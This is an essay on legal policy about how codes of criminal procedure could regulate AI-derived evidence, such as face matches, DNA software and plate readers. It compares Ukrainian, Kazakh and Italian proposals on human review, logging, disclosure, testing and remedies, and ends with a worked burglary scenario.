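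The Ukrainian lawyers Tsyganiuk and Lehkykh (Циганюк and Легких, 2025), in *Використання штучного інтелекту у кримінальному провадженні* ("Use of Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Proceedings"), favour a special set of rules on AI within Ukraine's code of criminal procedure. The rules would classify AI systems by risk, ban fully automated decisions in decisive procedural acts, and require human control for which a person is accountable.

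Ukrainian courts already handle AI-derived evidence without such rules. Shevchuk, Morozova and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Proceedings*, found that the defence asked to exclude this evidence in 73.5% of the cases they studied, and that courts granted 41.2% of these motions. If there was one motion per case, judges excluded the evidence in about three cases out of ten. Without a statutory test, judges have to devise their own, and these may differ from one judge to the next.

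Italy has gone furthest towards changing its code of criminal procedure. In June 2026 the government sent parliament a draft decree, Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). It would add Article 359-ter to the code, covering live facial recognition and other live biometric identification. Most of the decree's other rules on police use of AI, including a general duty of human review, would remain outside the code.

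The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August, with changes that followed a warning from the European Union, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) reports that the changes mainly concern the collection of biometric data in public places. Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists new safeguards, including checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, a ban on permanent biometric archives, and the deletion of images after seven days. The provisions discussed below come from the June draft.

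### Named technologies or any machine conclusion

Article 359-ter regulates one named technology, which lets it be precise. A judge must set the area, name the people sought and limit the search to 15 days at a time, but can extend it. An officer can tell at once whether the article applies. But the article would not cover the chatbot transcript in the Brazilian stadium case, a DNA program, or software that flags drivers by their routes. A 2020 law that regulated only face recognition would not have covered chatbots three years later.

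A rule that covers all AI stays useful for longer, but it needs a definition of AI. The Kazakh scholars would define it as software or equipment that can analyse, predict and learn in ways that go beyond a predefined algorithm. A DNA program such as TrueAllele might not meet this definition, because it follows equations that its developers fixed in advance. A prosecutor could even argue that a face-matching network no longer meets it once its developers have stopped training the network.

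A code could avoid this argument by regulating machine conclusions, whatever kind of software infers them. The duties should depend on what police do with a conclusion. Attaching the same duties to every conclusion would cover too much, since even a plate reader infers something each time it turns a picture into letters. If a misread plate only leads Detective Osei to ring the wrong van owner, the code needs to require very little. If officers are about to force the owner out of his van at gunpoint, somebody should first look at the photograph of the plate.

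Technical details, such as accuracy thresholds for each type of tool, can go into regulations that a minister updates. The Italian draft, for example, leaves the minimum accuracy for live identification to a ministerial decree. This approach keeps the code short, but it lets a minister lower a threshold with much less debate than amending the code would involve.

### Four principles for machine evidence

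*Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* offers a framework for the contents of such a chapter. It starts from the observation that cross-examination works best against a witness who lies or misremembers on one occasion. A program can repeat the same error in every case, and its programmer can explain only roughly why it gave a particular answer. Much of the scrutiny therefore has to happen before trial. The chapter proposes four principles:

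- *Early safeguards*: developers and independent testers look for errors and bias before anyone uses the results as proof.
- *Access*: the defence can run the program with different inputs, see its earlier outputs and, where necessary, read the source code. It can also use the state's tools to look for evidence of innocence.
- *Contestation*: the accused can consult experts, and defence representatives have a say when developers design and test the tools.
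- *Competent fact-finding with a human in it*: whoever decides the case can weigh the evidence properly, and people keep the power to show mercy or refuse an unjust result.

The last principle allows more automation than it first seems to. The chapter accepts that a legislature might take some purely factual questions away from jurors, such as whether a traffic light was red, as long as people still judge whether the defendant drove recklessly. This division is sensible for traffic cases but would have been little use in the stadium case, where the accusation rested almost entirely on the factual question of which word the man said.

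The principles are easy to agree with, but they are too general to guide an officer deciding what to do with a face match. A code needs more specific provisions, and each has drawbacks.

### Which steps may software take by itself?

Kaplina, Tumanyants and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Criminal Procedure*, conclude that only auxiliary uses of AI carry minimal risk. Court transcripts and standard forms are good examples. But they also count summarising and organising the evidence as auxiliary, which seems too generous. If the summary of forty interviews omits the neighbour who saw two teenagers climb the yard wall, Osei may spend a month investigating the wrong man.

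Tsyganiuk and Lehkykh's ban on automated decisions is too narrow in a different way. It covers decisive procedural acts, presumably including charges and detention orders, but probably not a traffic stop or an entry on a watch list. The Kazakh proposals are too broad. They would require a judge's permission before police use AI to analyse any data that affects someone's private life. That would restrain software that studies everyone's journeys, but Osei would also need a judge's permission before a program could transcribe a voicemail she had already obtained lawfully.

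A more workable rule would let software search, sort and compare data that police already hold lawfully for that purpose. A person would have to decide before police stop, search or arrest someone, put him on a watch list, or start a covert conversation with him. Broad searches of the records of people who are not suspects would need separate permission, as the German constitutional court's reasoning suggests.

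This might have spared Grace Knowles, the driver an officer stopped because her number plate showed "suspicious travel patterns". Somebody would have had to look at those patterns before the stop, and might have noticed that the camera coverage was patchy.

Critics can object that criminals will escape while police wait for approval. Italy's draft addresses this with an emergency procedure that lets police start a live search immediately. Police must ask the prosecutor for approval within 12 hours, the prosecutor must ask a judge within 24 hours of the start, and the judge then has 48 hours to rule. The procedure is reasonable when someone has abducted a child, but police could search for a person for three days before a judge has ruled. A code that allows such exceptions should at least require police to report how often they use them.

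### When does a conclusion need other evidence?

The Italian draft forbids any decision with adverse legal effects that rests solely on a face match from recorded video. Like the American "sole basis" laws, it leaves open how much other evidence police need. A stricter provision would forbid an arrest or conviction based on a machine's identification of a person unless other evidence supports the identification, and would not count evidence that merely results from the match. It would also require police to record and disclose anything that contradicts the match.

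Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, would have benefited most from the duty to record contrary evidence. She could prove she was in Tennessee at the time, and a detective required to record the suspect's whereabouts on the day of the fraud would have had to ask about them.

*Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* mentions a proposal that one machine's opinion shouldn't be enough to convict unless a second expert system corroborates it. Two DNA programs that make different assumptions could usefully check each other. Two face-matching programs would provide a weaker check, because developers may have trained them on similar photographs and both would analyze the same blurred picture. If one wrongly matches a lookalike, the other may well do the same. A phone record that places the suspect elsewhere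 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the picture or the training photographs.

If the code requires corroboration, police will sometimes be unable to arrest a guilty person. If a stranger punches someone at a bus stop and runs away, a match to a camera image may be the only evidence against him. Detectives could still use the match as a lead and ask the man where he was, but he might refuse to answer. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring less corroboration for a brief search than for an arrest, and by exempting exact copies of files that a person has already examined.

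### Who reviews, and what must they write?

Article 3 of the Italian draft requires a qualified person to review a machine's result before police use it in any measure that affects someone's legal position. Each force chooses its reviewers and must document the review. The duty is fairly broad, since it isn't limited to face recognition. But the article does not require the reviewer to see the original material, to form a view before seeing the result, or to give reasons.

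The same article also states that police take on no duties beyond those in the EU's AI Act. Police could therefore argue that the Italian duty of review does not bind them until the Act's postponed rules on human oversight apply. Antigone, an Italian group that campaigns for rights in criminal justice, instead wants protection above the European minimum wherever EU law allows it.

A better provision would give the reviewer the recording, picture or data itself, and any evidence against the software's finding. She would write down her own finding before seeing the software's, where the task allows, and then explain why she agrees or disagrees. In the stadium case, the investigator would have had to listen to the clip, write down what he heard, and explain why the state laboratory was wrong. He might have admitted he couldn't tell, and the prosecutor would then have had much less reason to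 bring the charge.

The Kazakh and Ukrainian proposals require AI to remain auxiliary, but this requirement rules out very little. The chatbots in Brazil were formally auxiliary too, since a prosecutor signed the charge. Written reasons are harder to fake, because a judge can compare them with the recording. An officer could still have a chatbot write the reasons, so the code should let the court question her about them.

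*Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* would also require a human expert to vouch for a machine's result and risk liability for injustices caused by its errors. The expert would then have a strong motive to check the result. If the risk is too great, though, good experts will refuse the work, and those who still accept it may be the ones who worry least about mistakes.

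A more serious objection is that the reviewer may be less accurate than the machine. In the face-matching experiments, people who overruled a good system were often wrong. If the code lets reviewers reject any result, they will reject some correct identifications. The code could instead treat disagreement as a reason to look further. Police would not act on the disputed match, but they could send the pictures to a second examiner who didn't know what the reviewer or the machine had concluded. This takes time, and most forces would probably drop a minor case, such as a stolen bicycle, instead.

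### What must police record?

The Ukrainian proposal would attach a technical file to the record of every investigative step that used AI. The file would list the model's type and version, the sources of its data, and known biases and error figures. A lawyer who received it could learn, for example, that nobody had tested the program on pictures taken at night.

Such a file describes the tool, so the code should also require a log of what police did with it. The Italian draft would require automatic, unalterable logs of face recognition, kept for five years. The Kazakh proposals would make investigators log every stage of the processing when they use AI to examine a phone or server. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* adds that the defence should receive earlier runs and all the candidates a search returned. These records could reveal that an investigator ran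 the tool several times and kept only the result he wanted.

Lawyers for Alek Schott, the Texas driver, had to piece together messages that a deputy had deleted. An unalterable log on the agency's own system could have shown them whether software or an agent had first picked him out.

The difficulty of keeping the program itself is a stronger objection than the cost of storing text, which is low. If police use a commercial chatbot, its maker may withdraw that version within a year, leaving a log of a program that nobody can run. The code could let police use such programs for leads but not as evidence. Five years is also rather short for keeping the log. Convictions based on the Post Office's Horizon system took much longer to overturn, and a person serving twenty years for murder should still be able to get the log in the nineteenth year. Police should keep it at least as long as the case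 file.

### What must they tell the defence and the judge?

When police ask a judge for a warrant, they should disclose that software produced the suspect's name, how it did so and what else it returned. Under this rule, the detective in *Tolbert*, the Cleveland murder case, would have had to write that a face search had returned eight photographs, two of them of Tolbert, and that the picture used for the search came from a shop rather than the murder scene. The judge might still have approved the warrant. But no one would have disputed whether the detective had hidden the source, and the trial judge might not have excluded the pistol.

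Under a useful rule in the Italian draft, a ministerial decree would specify the technical information that the judge must receive with a request for live identification, including accuracy tests and how the system handles errors. The defence would get less information, because only the competent authorities would have access to the logs of live searches. They could use the logs in criminal proceedings, but the draft doesn't expressly give the defence a copy. The notice that follows each use goes to the data protection authority, not to the people the system scanned.

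*Decreto attuativo della legge sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), by the Italian criminal lawyers' association Unione Camere Penali Italiane, argues that Article 359-ter does nothing to keep out opaque systems, so courts may rely on results that neither the parties nor the judge can fully check. The association wants results that experts can explain, verify and refute. Verifying and refuting seem more important than explaining, since a defence expert can show that a program gives wrong results without knowing why.

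The defence needs practical access to forensic software in order to test it. Defendants in the United States report that some training courses on such software admit only law enforcement, and some academic researchers have been unable to get licences to study it. A right to test the software is of little use if the maker refuses to sell it to the people who would test it. The code should therefore make access for the defence a condition of using the tool in court.

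The accused also needs a procedure for raising the challenge. Kaplina and colleagues would let him appeal against both the decision and the way police used the tool, including the data they put into it. The Brazilian defendant's lawyers sought habeas corpus instead, which the court below considered too narrow for re-examining evidence when the accused was at liberty (STJ, 2026). With a specific right of appeal, he might not have needed to take the dispute through three levels of court.

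Police will object that disclosure teaches criminals how to avoid detection. This is a fair worry, since traffickers could learn which routes attract attention. It justifies delaying disclosure or limiting it to a closed hearing with a security-cleared lawyer, but not permanent secrecy when the software's conclusion put someone in prison.

### What testing must come before use?

*Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* describes a review of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol device used in several American states, that took place only after police had started using it. A software expert documented 19,500 errors in the device's code, nine of which he believed could affect the reading. The court still admitted the readings, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had caused a false reading in that case, but it ordered changes for the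 future. A review before police bought the device would have done more for drivers who had already been convicted.

A code could bar a machine's conclusions from court unless independent testers had tried the tool in conditions like those of the case. The chapter suggests that this testing could be confidential, like American regulators' reviews of new medicines, so that makers need not publish their source code. Such a rule would have stopped Cybercheck, a program that supposedly traced suspects' phones from public data, long before a defence team hired private investigators to look into its founder.

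Tsyganiuk and Lehkykh would require whichever side offers an AI's conclusion to prove that police obtained the data lawfully, that nobody altered it, that others can verify the method, and that someone can explain in court which features produced the result. The last requirement would exclude most neural networks, including very accurate ones. Since it applies to both sides, it could also prevent a defendant from using a good face match to show that police have the wrong man. Virginia's face recognition law wisely lets defendants use matches this way.

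Testing can show how often a DNA program wrongly includes someone, but not whether a particular likelihood ratio is ten times too high, because no true value exists to compare it with. A rule that demands a tool "without bias" must also define bias, because a tool can treat two groups equally by some measures and unequally by another. Suppose a program predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 500 will reoffend, and in the second 200. The program catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. But it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 20%, and only 40 of the 800 in the second, or 5%.

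The maker of COMPAS, an American risk-assessment program, and journalists who criticised it had this kind of dispute over Black and white defendants, and both sides' figures were correct. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can satisfy both measures, so legislators have to choose which matters more for each kind of decision. If a flag can keep someone in jail, there is a strong case for comparing the share of harmless people in each group that the program wrongly flags.

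The best argument against compulsory testing is that by the time a laboratory finishes testing one version of the software, police may want the next, which is probably better. A national laboratory could spare small forces most of the cost by repeating a standard test for each new version, and each force could add a few hundred pictures from its own cameras. Until a new version has been tested, police could use it for leads, but in court they would sometimes have to rely on an older, worse program because its error rate is known.

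### What follows if police break the rules?

Under Article 359-ter, courts may not use results from live identification if police used it in a case the law does not permit or broke the rules on authorisation. The authorities must also delete the data, unless it is the object of an offence. This gives police a reason to ask the judge first.

The draft has a similar clause for live searches meant to prevent threats or find missing people, but none for the duty of human review or the rules on recorded video. If police skip the review or arrest someone solely because of a match from recorded video, the defence must rely on a general article of the Italian code that bars evidence obtained in breach of a legal prohibition. That article may be enough for the arrest rule, which is worded as a prohibition, but it is less likely to help when police skip the review. Yet most known wrongful arrests in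 America began with searches of recorded images, not live ones.

The draft also makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to fail to adopt safety or human-oversight measures for high-risk AI. The offence applies only if the failure endangers life, physical safety or the security of the state. An official whose unsupervised system led to an innocent woman being jailed for five months would therefore normally not be guilty. The criminal lawyers worry that the offence might cover lawyers who use AI in their own work.

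Excluding evidence is a good remedy for people who face trial, but it would not have helped Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man arrested in Kentucky over a cheque, because prosecutors dropped his case before trial. He had to sue the detective and argue about immunity. A code could instead give anyone in his position fixed compensation from the state for each day in custody, without proof that a particular officer was at fault. That would give the police a financial reason to make a few phone calls before arresting someone.

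Legislators must also decide what happens to evidence that police find by following a bad conclusion. Brazil's courts treat a spirit medium's letter as unreliable rather than unlawful, so police may use what it leads them to. If a code makes testing a legal duty, an untested match may become unlawful, and the stolen drills that police found because of it may become unusable too. Excluding both lets guilty people go free because a certificate is missing. A more proportionate rule would exclude the untested match, but exclude what police found through it only if they hid the software's role or deliberately ignored a safeguard. If an incomplete log makes no difference to the defence, discipline might be enough.

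### Keller's case under two codes

Suppose two countries each adopt half of these provisions. One has a *tool code*, which requires a full log, access for the defence and independent tests on the kind of picture police use. It then lets police act on a match without human review. The other has a *review code*, which requires no testing but forbids any coercive step until an examiner has compared the faces without seeing the score, agreed with the software and written down why.

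In both countries, the burglar forces the shop's back door at three in the morning. By four, a program has matched the face from the yard to Keller and detected his van on a road ten miles away. In tests on similar pictures, 95% of the names the program gave were right.

Under the tool code, a patrol stops the van and finds the drills. The defence later runs fifty pictures of its own through the same version of the program, and the court hears about the match together with its error rate. Under the review code, the patrol has to wait for the examiner, who starts work at eight. By then Keller has sold the drills. The examiner studies the blurred face and can't tell whether it is Keller's. Osei may still treat him as a lead and ask where he was, but she can't use the match to justify searching his flat.

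If Keller is innocent and was driving home from a night shift, the review code treats him much better, because he only gets a phone call. Under the tool code, police stop him at four in the morning, and if he is a builder with drills in his van, they probably arrest him.

The outcomes under the two codes are reversed if nobody has tested the program on pictures taken at night. The tool code then forbids police to act on the match, even if Keller is guilty and an experienced examiner feels sure of it. The review code lets them act as soon as the examiner agrees, even though the program may be wrong half the time.

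The table shows what would happen with 1,000 matches if an examiner confirmed 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The 20% is close to how often the volunteers in the face experiments mistook one person for another.

| Program | Code | Burglars police act against | Innocent people police act against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, right 95% of the time | Tool code | 950 | 50 |
| Tested, right 95% of the time | Review code | 760 | 10 |
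| Untested, in fact right 50% of the time | Tool code | 0 | 0 |
| Untested, in fact right 50% of the time | Review code | 400 | 100 |

With the tested program, the review code spares 40 innocent people but lets 190 burglars go, at least until detectives find other evidence. With the untested program, police following the review code catch 400 burglars they would miss under the tool code, but one in five of the people they act against is innocent. If a country adopted both codes' requirements, its police would act against 10 innocent people with the tested program and none with the untested one. Those 10 would look enough like the burglars to fool both the software and the examiner, and neither code requires anyone to ask them where they were at the time of the burglary.
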